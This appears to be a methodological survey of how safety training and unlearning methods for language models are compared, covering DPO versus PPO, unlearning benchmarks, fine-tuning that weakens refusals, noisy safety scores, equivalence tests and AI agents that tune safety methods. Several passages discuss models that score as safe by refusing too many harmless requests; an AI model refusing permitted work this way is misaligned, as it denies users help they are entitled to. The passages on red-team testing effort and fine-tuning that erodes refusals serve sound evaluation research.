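In the first safety comparison, DPO scored 55.4% and PPO scored 99.5%, but changing the starting model and the data raised DPO's score by 40 points without any change to its loss. Iterated DPO, which repeatedly generates new answers and has a reward model label them, was slightly safer than PPO. The claim that PPO wins in all cases therefore doesn't hold for safety alone. However, none of the DPO versions matched PPO's combination of safety and helpfulness.

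The selection metric also determines which DPO model represents the method. Xu's main results table uses the version with 95.8% safe answers. A developer who gave more weight to helpfulness might have picked the version with 80.8%, which was slightly more helpful than the first PPO model but much less safe.

Neither study measured how well the trained models resist deliberate attacks. An evaluation of ordinary requests can also give a high safety score to a model that refuses too much. When Xu's team removed both kinds of pairs from PPO's training data, the remaining preferences concerned only safety, and the model often refused to answer. It still scored 94.9% on safety, but its helpfulness fell to −8.04.

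## Judging comparisons of unlearning and safety fine-tuning methods

A preference-trained model can score well on safety by refusing too much, as Xu's experiments showed. Unlearning has a similar problem, because the easiest way to destroy dangerous knowledge is to damage the whole model. Researchers therefore measure both removal and utility, and have to decide how much utility they would give up for more removal. That decision determines which configuration tuning selects for each method, so it can change how the methods rank even when each gets the same number of trials.

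### How unlearning works

The surest way to make a model forget something, such as private data or information useful for making weapons, is to retrain it from scratch without the relevant data, but this is too expensive for large models. Researchers instead continue training the existing model using a forget set, which contains examples of what it should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. In experiments, they sometimes also train a retain model without the forget set and treat it as the ideal result.

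The classic baseline is gradient difference, which raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, write its objective as

L = −γ · E_forget[ ℓ(y|x) ] + α · E_retain[ ℓ(y|x) ],

where ℓ(y|x) = −log p(y|x) is the loss on answer y to question x, E is the average over a set, and γ and α are weights. A larger α gives utility more protection.

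The forget term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of an answer to be forgotten from 1% to 0.01% lowers L as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. Training can therefore keep distorting the model long after the model has stopped giving the answer, so the learning rate and the stopping point are very important.

Other methods try to limit this damage or avoid it:

- KL Min replaces the retain loss with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on the retain set. LLMU uses a similar penalty and also trains the model to give unrelated answers to forget questions.
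- NPO, a relative of DPO, pushes an answer down less strongly once it has become unlikely.
- IDK trains the model to answer forget questions with phrases like "I don't know".
- SCRUB moves the model's output probabilities away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set.
- RMU pushes the model's internal signals for the forget set toward a random direction.
- MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

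### Nine methods with a search for each

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests gradient difference, the seven methods above and plain gradient ascent (GA), which uses only the forget term, on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks it reviews used the same settings for every method.

They demonstrated the problem with KL Min and RMU on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for both, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, which appeared to do nothing. With 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both, KL Min outperformed RMU by a wide margin. A researcher who gave both methods the same learning rate could have reached either conclusion, depending on the rate.

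Chew and colleagues then built a benchmark from 139 people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models already knew, with five training images and ten test images for each. The questions were multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank or open-ended, and included either an image or the name in text. They tried four learning rates for each method except MANU, for which they tried four pruning levels. For NPO, SCRUB and RMU, they also tried three values of one other setting. They selected the configuration with the largest gap between the average retain score and the average forget score on the training examples.

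For each set, the table averages the six test scores from three question types, each tested with and without images. The ranking uses the difference between the two averages.

| Method | LLaVA, forget | LLaVA, retain | Difference | Qwen3-VL, forget | Qwen3-VL, retain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60.6 | 56.8 | −3.8 | 73.0 | 71.5 | −1.5 |
| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 7.6 | 61.2 | 53.6 |
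| SCRUB | 36.6 | 67.8 | 31.1 | 16.4 | 75.4 | 59.0 |
| IDK | 36.6 | 71.0 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 67.2 | 31.4 |
| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.9 | 38.0 | 69.4 | 31.3 |
| KL Min | 23.6 | 57.6 | 34.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 0.6 |
| MANU | 42.0 | 46.2 | 4.2 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 21.6 |
| LLMU | 38.9 | 40.5 | 1.6 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GA | 36.2 | 36.3 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 35.9 | −0.6 |
| NPO | 44.1 | 44.0 | −0.1 | 35.7 | 34.5 | −1.2 |

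Gradient difference came first on LLaVA by 26 points and second to SCRUB on Qwen3-VL. Chew and colleagues conclude that it has the strongest overall balance, which is true of the average over the two models. They also note that MANU, a newer method, had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark. But the two benchmarks differ in the knowledge to be removed and the test questions as well as in the tuning, so better tuning may not explain the reversal. Only the experiment with KL Min and RMU isolates the effect of shared settings.

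The searches were also small, with four to six distinct configurations per method and a single random seed. On Qwen3-VL, six of the eight methods with a learning rate did best at the highest rate tested. KL Min was one of them, and it removed almost nothing with a range that stopped at 2 × 10⁻⁵. It came third on LLaVA, where its range went up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, so its poor result on Qwen3-VL may come from the search range. Gradient difference also did best at its highest rate on both models, so a wider search might have helped it too.

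Training on the retain set can raise a method's retain score by teaching the model new facts, so the score measures more than preservation. On LLaVA, IDK raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about retained images from 40% to 88%, probably because this training taught the model those facts. The study's descriptions of GA and NPO mention no training on the retain set, and both methods reduced performance on the forget and retain sets about equally. Dorna and colleagues run NPO with a retain term, so their version may not rank last as NPO did in this study.

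### Did gradient difference win by removing too much?

On LLaVA, gradient difference answered 4% of the multiple-choice forget questions correctly with images and none with text, although guessing among four options would give 25%. The ranking rates this above guessing, but below-chance answers don't explain the result. If every multiple-choice forget score below 25% is counted as 25%, gradient difference falls from 60.9 to 53.3 on LLaVA, still far ahead of IDK's 34.4, and SCRUB still leads on Qwen3-VL, by 55.3 to 51.8.

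The open-ended answers are more worrying. Gradient difference scored zero on text-only forget questions with both models under ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the reference. Even a wrong answer usually repeats a few words of the right one, such as "was born in", so the models were probably producing broken text or nothing.

Gradient difference also badly damaged knowledge the models were meant to keep. On multiple-choice questions with images, accuracy fell from 72% to 48% on LLaVA, the largest drop of any method, and from 87% to 57% on Qwen3-VL, where only IDK lost more. A developer who could accept a loss of at most ten points on these questions would have to reject gradient difference for both models. Among the methods within that limit, IDK would have the best difference score on LLaVA and SCRUB the best on Qwen3-VL.

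An average over image and text questions can hide another failure. RMU cut Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice forget questions with images from 89% to 2%, but accuracy was still 84% when the question gave the name in text. RMU had mostly broken the link between the picture and the knowledge, so someone could still get the supposedly forgotten information by typing the name.

### When the ideal model loses

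Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, a text benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. A model first learns about the authors through fine-tuning and then has to forget a tenth of them, or 400 questions. The team used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and reports 27 tuning trials per method, although its listed grid for gradient difference has only 20 combinations.

They scored removal, utility and privacy. The privacy score is based on membership inference, in which an attacker uses the model's confidence to guess whether an example was in its training data. The score is high when the unlearned model and the retain model respond similarly to these attacks. A model that is unusually unsure about the forgotten authors scores badly, because its behavior shows that something was removed. The table gives some of the results, with harmonic means of the scores, which are low if any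 one score is low.

| Model | Removal | Utility | Privacy | Mean of removal and utility | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

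Gradient difference ranks first of the eight methods when only removal and utility count, but last when privacy is included. Its first place is an artifact of the scoring. The retain model, which is supposed to be the ideal, gets only 0.47 on the two-part score, less than six of the eight methods. (The paper prints 0.58 for it in both rankings, but that is its three-part score.) A model that never learned about the authors can still get parts of an answer right, and the removal score rises further when a method destroys even that ability.

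However, gradient difference's last place is not a fair measure of the method either. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's configuration by the mean of removal and utility, which favored a harsh configuration of gradient difference. They then ranked the chosen configurations partly by privacy, which they had not tuned for. A gentler configuration might have done much better on all three scores. Leaving privacy out of the tuning was realistic, because measuring it requires a retain model, which a developer would not normally have.

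Chew's score also lacks a retain model for comparison, so it could reward over-removal in the same way. The evidence for gradient difference is somewhat stronger there, because it still leads on LLaVA after the correction for guessing and the test used new images. But the zero scores on open-ended questions look much like the over-removal on TOFU.

Whether over-removal matters depends on the purpose. If a person asks a company to delete their data, the model should behave as if it had never been trained on it, so the retain model is the right standard. If the aim is to remove knowledge about weapons, a model that does worse on questions about weapons than an ordinary untrained one may be acceptable, as long as it remains useful for other work.

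### Equal tuning without a win for the baseline

Other evidence goes against gradient difference. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging the weights of several unlearned models to reduce tuning. For comparison, it gives seven existing methods seven tuning runs each on TOFU, using six language models. A language model judged the fluency, relevance and correctness of the answers to forget questions, and whether they contained invented facts. Gradient difference had the lowest score of the seven on every model, between 0.03 and 0.39, while the original models scored 5.0 to 6.3.

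On a statistical score for removal and retention, gradient difference did better than NPO on three of the six models. The difference between the two verdicts again has to do with how configurations were selected. Yang and colleagues chose them by extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer one has to supply before the model completes the rest. This measure doesn't separate polite refusals from gibberish, so tuning didn't penalize configurations that produced gibberish.

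Their results on WMDP are more relevant to safety. This benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The team started from each method's best TOFU configuration and made five more tuning runs per method. The table gives combined accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, and separate accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

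| Method | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 52.8% | 58.5% |
| Gradient difference | 27.0% | 44.4% |
| NPO | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| SimNPO | 29.0% | 50.5% |
| WGA | 27.7% | 51.0% |
| SatImp | 27.6% | 51.5% |
| LUNAR | 27.0% | 50.2% |
| BS-T | 26.6% | 52.6% |

All seven methods brought hazardous knowledge close to the 25% that guessing would give, so they differ mainly in utility. Gradient difference lost 14 points on MMLU, and the others lost 6 to 8. This comparison is clearer than one in which removal and utility both vary, because no one has to decide how to weigh them. However, its baselines leave out RMU, which the WMDP paper introduced along with the benchmark.

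### An equal search by a method's own inventors

Researchers who propose a new method can tune competing methods as thoroughly as their own. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested 100 configurations of each method with five random seeds, or 500 runs per method, in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*. Their method, partial model collapse (PMC), generates several new answers to each question whose answer the model should forget, tends to pick those least like the model's original answer, and trains the model on them. Over many rounds, the model's answers drift from the original without any training on the answers to be forgotten.

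They plotted removal against utility instead of combining the two, so readers can choose their own balance. On TOFU, PMC could remove more at a given level of utility than gradient difference, NPO and the other baselines for all three models tested.

Each method got the same number of trials, but the search spaces favored PMC in small ways. NPO and SimNPO always trained for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, while PMC trained for up to 20. This may not have mattered, because in a separate test the baselines stopped improving after about 10. The inventors also changed PMC's search ranges from model to model but kept each baseline's grid the same, which suggests that they had adapted PMC's ranges to the models. On the largest model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, they ran each configuration once and left out DPO and NPO because they required too much computation.

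The choice of score is a bigger concern. Scholten and colleagues used ROUGE-L to measure removal by how little the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. PMC's training rewards low ROUGE-L overlap with the model's original answers, which were nearly identical to the correct ones after fine-tuning. Unlike its rivals, PMC therefore trained almost directly on the test score. After PMC training, the Llama model typically answered forget questions with empty text, which has no overlap and so gets a perfect score of 1. The same model scored only 0.75 before it had learned anything about the fictitious authors, so scores above 0.75 reward over-removal.

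ROUGE is also a fairly weak detector of knowledge. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics on 30 models trained with the TOFU facts and 30 trained without them. In a random pair with one model from each group, ROUGE is higher for the model trained with the facts 79% of the time, compared with 92% for extraction strength.

Some of PMC's advantages don't depend on this score. Scholten's team turned 84 of the forget questions into multiple-choice questions and checked which option each model ranked least likely. After NPO, that option was often the correct answer, so an attacker could recover forgotten facts by picking it. PMC showed no such pattern. Scores far below chance, like those of gradient difference on LLaVA, are suspect for the same reason, because they may still give information about the answer.

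### Keeping a model safe during fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, for example to answer questions about a product. This can weaken the model's refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Some protective methods add examples of refusals to the training data, others limit how much fine-tuning can change the model, and others repair the model afterward. Their natural baseline is plain fine-tuning, which has its own learning rate and training length to tune.

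Here, utility means how well the model learns the new task. A very low learning rate would preserve safety because the model hardly changes, so a fair comparison requires similar task performance. Suppose a model trained by plain fine-tuning with default settings reaches 80% accuracy on the task and answers 30% of harmful requests, while one trained with a protective method reaches 79% and answers 12%. If plain fine-tuning with a lower learning rate also produced a model that reached 79% but answered 14%, the protective method would account for 2 points of the 18-point reduction in harmful requests answered.

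It is hard to tell how often this happens, because researchers have seldom varied the settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments in this area usually consist of one run with fixed settings, and that the effects of the learning rate and optimizer were largely unexplored. Earlier studies disagreed even about the effect of training length. One found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, and another found that harm generally increased with longer training.

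Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset and saved the model after each of five epochs. They tested safety with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, and scored harmfulness as the share the model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination, and further epochs either increased harmfulness or left it at the higher level.

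Another experiment kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with answers from the Llama model itself. Training on these harmed safety far less, so the content or format of the answers seems to matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. Rewriting training answers in the model's own style could therefore be a simple baseline for methods meant to protect safety, although a model trained only on its own answers may learn little about the new task.

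The study did not test any protective methods or vary the learning rate. It is a reason to ask for better-tuned baselines, but not evidence that the gains reported for these methods are false.

### How noisy safety scores are

After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model's harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. This was the most extreme case in the study, but a researcher who ran each method once could easily mistake such a gap for the effect of a protective method.

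A rough calculation shows how much repeating runs helps. The highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution are on average 2.33 standard deviations apart, so a range of 0.09 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. If two equally safe methods are each run once, their scores would differ by more than 0.1 about 7% of the time. With five runs each, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores falls from about 0.055 to 0.024.

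Sampling temperature also adds uncertainty. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one model could have found the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear effect. Published safety benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, which is one more reason not to copy a baseline's score from another paper.

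More training runs don't reduce the error that comes from using a small set of test requests. If a model fulfills 80% of requests, the standard error from the choice of requests is about 2 percentage points with 440 requests and 4 points with 100. SORRY-Bench has only ten requests in each of its 44 categories, so at that rate the score for one category has a standard error of about 13 points. Testing both methods on the same requests cancels some of this error, but the result may still not hold for other requests.

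Automated judges introduce their own errors. Fraser and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each answer fulfilled the request, and they cite a 2025 study by Beyer and colleagues in which different judges disagreed about the same text. A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how harmful an answer is. In one example, answers from two fine-tuned models both counted as fulfilling a request for hate speech, but one was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic.

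A judge that makes the same kinds of errors for every method mostly shrinks the measured differences between them. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful answers and flags 5% of safe ones. True rates of harmful answers of 20% and 10% would then appear as 22% and 13.5%, a gap of 8.5 points instead of 10. A judge whose errors depend on an answer's style is more dangerous. If one method makes answers vague or garbled and the judge tends to count such answers as refusals, that method could appear safer than another that produces just as much harmful content.

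## Running an equal-budget comparison of safety training methods

Unequal tuning, a lucky seed, a small test set or a biased judge can each make a worse safety training method look better. Researchers can prevent much of this by deciding on the comparison's design before training starts. Suppose a team has invented a new way to train refusals and wants to know whether it is better than older methods.

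### State the claim and the gap that matters

The claim that "the new method is safer" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify a rival method, a budget or a limit on lost utility. A testable claim could be that, after 30 tuning trials for each method on chat models with about 8 billion parameters, models trained with the new method give harmful answers at least 2 percentage points less often than models trained with DPO, and their accuracy on ordinary tasks is at most 1 point below the original model's.

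The 2 points should be the smallest gap that would change someone's decision. Medical researchers use similar thresholds. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm pain scale, on which 9 mm is the smallest difference that matters to people with lower back pain, because that is when they begin to feel "slightly better". A safety team can choose its threshold by estimating how many harmful answers a gap would represent. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, a 2-point gap is a difference of 200 harmful answers a day. A method that needs expensive human labeling might have to prevent more than that to be worth adopting.

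Before seeing results, the team has to set the margin within which two methods count as equivalent. Otherwise it could choose the margin that gives the conclusion it wants. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested whether language models that route words to their subnetworks in different ways perform equally well. Five of ten pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten did when the margin was 0.03.

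The team should also name one main comparison. Four methods form six pairs, and comparing each pair on three base models gives 18 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 18 would come out significant even if all the methods were equally good.

### Fix the methods, the search and the budget

Following the rules for choosing baselines, the team compares four methods: the new method, the new method without its novel part, DPO as a strong older method, and supervised fine-tuning on refusals as the simplest option. All four take about the same time per run, so the team can measure the budget in trials. GPU-hours would be fairer if the comparison included PPO, which takes longer per run because it generates answers during training.

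Each method gets 30 configurations, with one training run for each, and then ten runs of the winner with new seeds. That comes to

4 × (30 + 10) = 160 runs per base model,

or 480 runs for three base models. At 4 hours a run, the experiment takes 1,920 GPU-hours, which is ten days on eight GPUs. The team could instead train every configuration with three seeds, which would make it less likely to pick a merely lucky one. But this would raise the total to 400 runs per model, or leave only ten configurations per method at the same cost. Using one seed covers more settings, and the final runs show how much of the winner's score was luck.

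The team must also choose a search procedure. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) tuned unlearning methods with Bayesian optimization, starting each search from the method's recommended settings. Several older methods did markedly better than earlier papers had reported, and RMU overtook several newer methods on the TOFU benchmark. Starting from recommended settings lets a baseline benefit from its inventors' work. Random search lacks this advantage, but it produces valid best-of-k curves. The team can use random search and report results from the recommended settings separately.

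A team should also check the ranges, because the best value often lies at the edge. Akhtar and colleagues began with 12 configurations for each optimizer, added six beyond the original ranges, and used five more as a final check. The final learning rates for AdamW and Muon were both inside the ranges. But best-of-k curves need independent trials, so a team that wants them should set the ranges in a small pilot, run the same pilot for every method, and count those runs in the budget.

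### Choose how tuning picks the winner

The team picks the configuration with the lowest harm among those that meet a floor on utility. A weighted average of safety and utility is simple, but it can hide a loss of utility that no developer would accept behind a large gain in safety. The result of the selection depends on the floor, so the team should repeat it with a second, looser floor.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how much the floor matters. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behavior. In one experiment, the agents optimized the score on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while methods within the refusal limit closed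 28.6%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The team therefore needs one floor for accuracy on ordinary tasks and another for the share of harmless requests the model answers.

The team also needs enough test questions to tell whether a configuration meets the floor. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 points with 1,000 questions and 0.5 with 10,000. With the smaller set, whether a configuration met a one-point limit would depend largely on chance. If no configuration of a method meets the floor, the team should report that instead of relaxing the floor for that method alone.

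Scoring 120 tuning runs per base model with an expensive judge may cost too much, so researchers often select with a cheaper score. Yüce and colleagues did this, and a method called FUNDIAL scored 0.712 on the cheaper score, close to the 0.717 of their own method, ATWU. On the final score, which used a language model as judge, FUNDIAL reached 35.4 and ATWU 78.1. If the cheaper score is misleading for one method, tuning picks the wrong configuration for that method, however many trials it gets. The team should first check that the two scores agree on a few models from every method.

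### Keep the tuning data apart from the test

The simplest way to get separate validation and test prompts is to split one dataset at random. This keeps lucky results on particular validation prompts from carrying over to the test score, but both halves still have the same style and definition of harm. Testing on a different dataset is a stricter check.

Chen and colleagues found that a safety training method can do much better on the benchmark it was optimized for than on others. They gave each of three groups of agents a different benchmark of harmful requests. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, depending on the group. But when the researchers tested each group's winning method on benchmarks the group had not optimized for, the average change was close to zero. A test drawn from the same benchmark could have shown an improvement that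 did not carry over to the others.

In the main experiments, the agents optimized three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers then used another benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen one with Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior. They did not use Petri scores to select anything. The refusal team can do the same. It should also use a different judge for the test than for tuning, because tuning can favor answers that exploit one judge's mistakes. People should check a sample of the answers without knowing which method produced them.

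Training data can leak into the test too. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) warn that a model appears safer if its training prompts came from the same dataset as the test. They propose that each new benchmark include a small set of prompts for development, and that researchers use the full benchmark only for their main claims.

The team freezes its chosen configurations and analysis code before using the test set. Akhtar's team followed this rule and evaluated each selected model on the test set once.

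### Rerun the winners and report several budgets

Part of the winning configuration's validation score comes from its seed, so the team trains it ten more times and averages only the new runs. Using the same ten seeds for every method removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

The ten runs measure only the configuration that this search found. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between which candidate looked best in one search and how well the whole procedure would do if someone repeated it and used the result on new data. A developer who plans to tune the method on a new model needs to know how well the whole procedure would do.

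Best-of-k curves come closer to that answer. After the freeze, the team can score all the tuning runs on the test set and calculate the expected harm and utility of the configuration it would have selected after 5, 15 or 30 trials. Suppose the new method's harmful-response rate falls from 7% with 5 trials to 3% with 30, while DPO's falls from 5.5% to 5%. A laboratory that can run only 5 trials should then keep DPO. The report should give utility next to each rate, because one method might barely meet the utility floor while another is well above it.

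The team should also publish its tuning log and its results for each prompt. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the sources had released the individual answers for the relevant tasks, so readers could not rerun the comparison. A safety team may have good reason to withhold harmful answers, but it can still publish the judge's verdict on each prompt.

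### What 400 test prompts can show

Suppose that the test has 400 prompts, and that the harmful-response rate is 5% for DPO and 3% for the new method. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.05 × 0.95/400 + 0.03 × 0.97/400) = 0.0138,

or 1.4 points. The gap of 2 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and a two-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.96. The test therefore can't separate the methods, although the new one produced 40% fewer harmful answers.

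The team would need about 1,500 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5% and 3%. Beyer and colleagues report that common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers used as few as 40.

Pairing may help more cheaply, since both models answer the same prompts. McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which the models agree and asks whether the rest favor one model. With one model from each method, 5% and 3% mean 20 and 12 harmful answers. The result depends on how many of these come from the same prompts:

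| Both models fail | Only DPO's fails | Only the new one fails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |

If both models fail on the same 10 prompts, 400 prompts are enough to find a significant difference. A new study that expected this much overlap would need about 590 prompts for 80% power, instead of 1,500. Pairing doesn't help if the models fail on different prompts.

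The ten final runs give 4,000 answers per method, but these answers are not independent, because every run uses the same 400 prompts. Treating them as independent would put the gap at 4.6 standard errors. The team should average each method's ten verdicts on each prompt, take the difference between the methods, and calculate the standard error from how these 400 differences vary.

Researchers should also calculate the variation between seeds. In the noisiest case that Fraser's team found, the standard deviation was about 4 points. If harmful-response rates varied that much, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of 1.8 points with ten runs of each, and adding prompts would not reduce that error.

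### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

Finding no significant difference does not show that the methods are equally safe. In the unpaired example, the 90% confidence interval for DPO's rate minus the new method's runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points. It includes zero, but it also includes a difference of 4 points, twice the gap that the team said would matter. A smaller test would have produced an even wider interval, so if a non-significant result counted as proof of equality, equality would be easiest to show with the weakest experiments.

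An equivalence test can show that any difference between two methods is probably too small to matter, though no test can show that they are exactly equal. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST). The researcher sets a margin m in advance. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference of m or more in one direction, and the other checks the opposite direction. If both succeed at the 5% level, the methods count as equivalent within m. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies between −m and m. The example's interval, from −0.3 to 4.3, includes zero and extends beyond a margin of 2 points, so it shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

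Two results can also be both significantly different and equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models' accuracy in the two languages was equivalent within a margin of 10 points. Four models did significantly better in one language, but by at most 4.8 points, so their results still counted as equivalent.

Singh gives a formula for the number of test items that a paired equivalence test needs:

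n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) · √p_d / m )²,

where p_d is the share of items that one model gets right and the other wrong. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero and aims for 80% power, but it delivers only 60%. Each one-sided test fails 20% of the time, and equivalence requires both to succeed. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the number of items by 39%.

Suppose DPO and the new method both have a true failure rate of 4%, and half of each method's failures are on prompts where the other also fails, so p_d is also 4%. With one model trained by each method, showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 860 prompts. A margin of 1 point would take about 3,400, since halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

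A developer who wants to keep a cheaper method needs only one of the two tests, the one that rules out its being much worse. The utility floor also needs only that test. Chen's team rejected a method if the 95% interval for its score on a capability benchmark fell entirely below the base model's. On a small benchmark, the interval could be so wide that a method with a serious loss would still pass. A stricter rule would accept a method only if its interval excluded a loss larger than the floor allows.

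### Looking equally hard for failures

Fixed prompts measure how often a model fails on requests that someone has already written. Developers also have testers look for new failures, and the number they find depends on how many attempts they make. If each independent attempt on a task has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, 10 attempts will produce at least one harmful answer on 18% of tasks, and 50 attempts will do so on 64%. Two equally safe models would seem very different if one team stopped after 10 attempts per task and the other after 50.

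Testing effort therefore needs a budget, as tuning does. Every method should get the same number of attempts, the same testing time and the same stopping rule. The testers should also have similar skill and the same access to each model. Testers get better with practice, so the team should vary the order in which they see the models and hide which method produced each one.

Reusing old failures creates a subtler imbalance. If testers collect prompts on which the DPO-trained model failed and try them on the new method's model, the new model will probably fail less often even if it is no safer, because the prompts were selected for the DPO model's weaknesses. A fair comparison needs a fresh search against each model, or prompts that the team wrote without testing either.

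Automated tests can also differ unintentionally. Beyer and colleagues measured how often one automated test made the same Llama model fail. The rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on small differences in message formatting, numerical precision and other details, although each version was a reasonable way to run the test.

### Severe failures and other base models

Yes-or-no verdicts don't measure severity. The new method's 12 harmful answers could include three that are truly dangerous, while DPO's 20 include none. The team should decide in advance what counts as severe and report those failures separately.

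Even a perfect result provides little evidence about rare failures. If a model gives no severe answers to n independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of severe answers is about 3/n. For 400 prompts, this is 0.75%, or up to 75 severe answers a day for a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a severe answer. Chen and colleagues add that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring.

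The ranking may also change with the base model. The table shows scores for some of the unlearning methods that Yüce and colleagues tuned. Each score is the reduction in unwanted knowledge minus the loss of other knowledge. RWKU, the second benchmark, tests knowledge about real public figures.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, TOFU | Phi-3 Mini, RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 91.7 | 58.7 |
| SimNPO | 62.8 | 22.1 |
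| WGA | 62.1 | 51.9 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 8.5 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4 | 45.2 |

Gradient difference comes last in the first column but beats NPO and SimNPO by more than 20 points in the second. The model and the benchmark both changed between columns, so the table doesn't show which caused the reversal. Each score also comes from a single final run. The refusal team can separate the model's effect from the benchmark's by running the same tests on all three of its base models. It should report the three results individually, because an average could hide a model on which the new method does harm. With only three models, if two methods were equally good, one or the other would still lead on all three a quarter of the time by chance.

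### When AI agents do the tuning

Chen and colleagues also compared their agents with people in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which appears on the research blog of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten types of unsafe behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training a small model for about half an hour and reading its score. For seven of the types, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%.

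Each agent result is the best of about 150 scored methods, while people submitted about four ideas per problem and could not revise them after seeing a score. If all the methods had been equally good apart from luck, the agents would still have had the best one on all seven problems about 80% of the time. The best human idea for deception even came with settings described as "starting values to tune". Chen and colleagues acknowledge the upward bias and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

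The imbalance depends on the unit of measurement, however. At the study's rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, the agents' work on each problem cost up to $960 and the humans' up to about $5,100, excluding computing time. The agents also took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea. If they worked at a steady pace, they had tried about 20 methods by then, still several times as many as the humans had.

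Another experiment in the study came closer to giving human and agent ideas equal search. Agents began 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from their own, with the same tools and time, and did about equally well from both. This suggests that the agents' lead came more from repeated testing than from better initial ideas. But the agents could abandon the human idea, and the study reports no equivalence test. A direct comparison would either let people revise their ideas after seeing scores or count only the agents' first proposals.

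The same question applies to similar claims. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that its safety fine-tuning agent outperformed "non-adaptive baselines", which suggests that only the agent could learn from its results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

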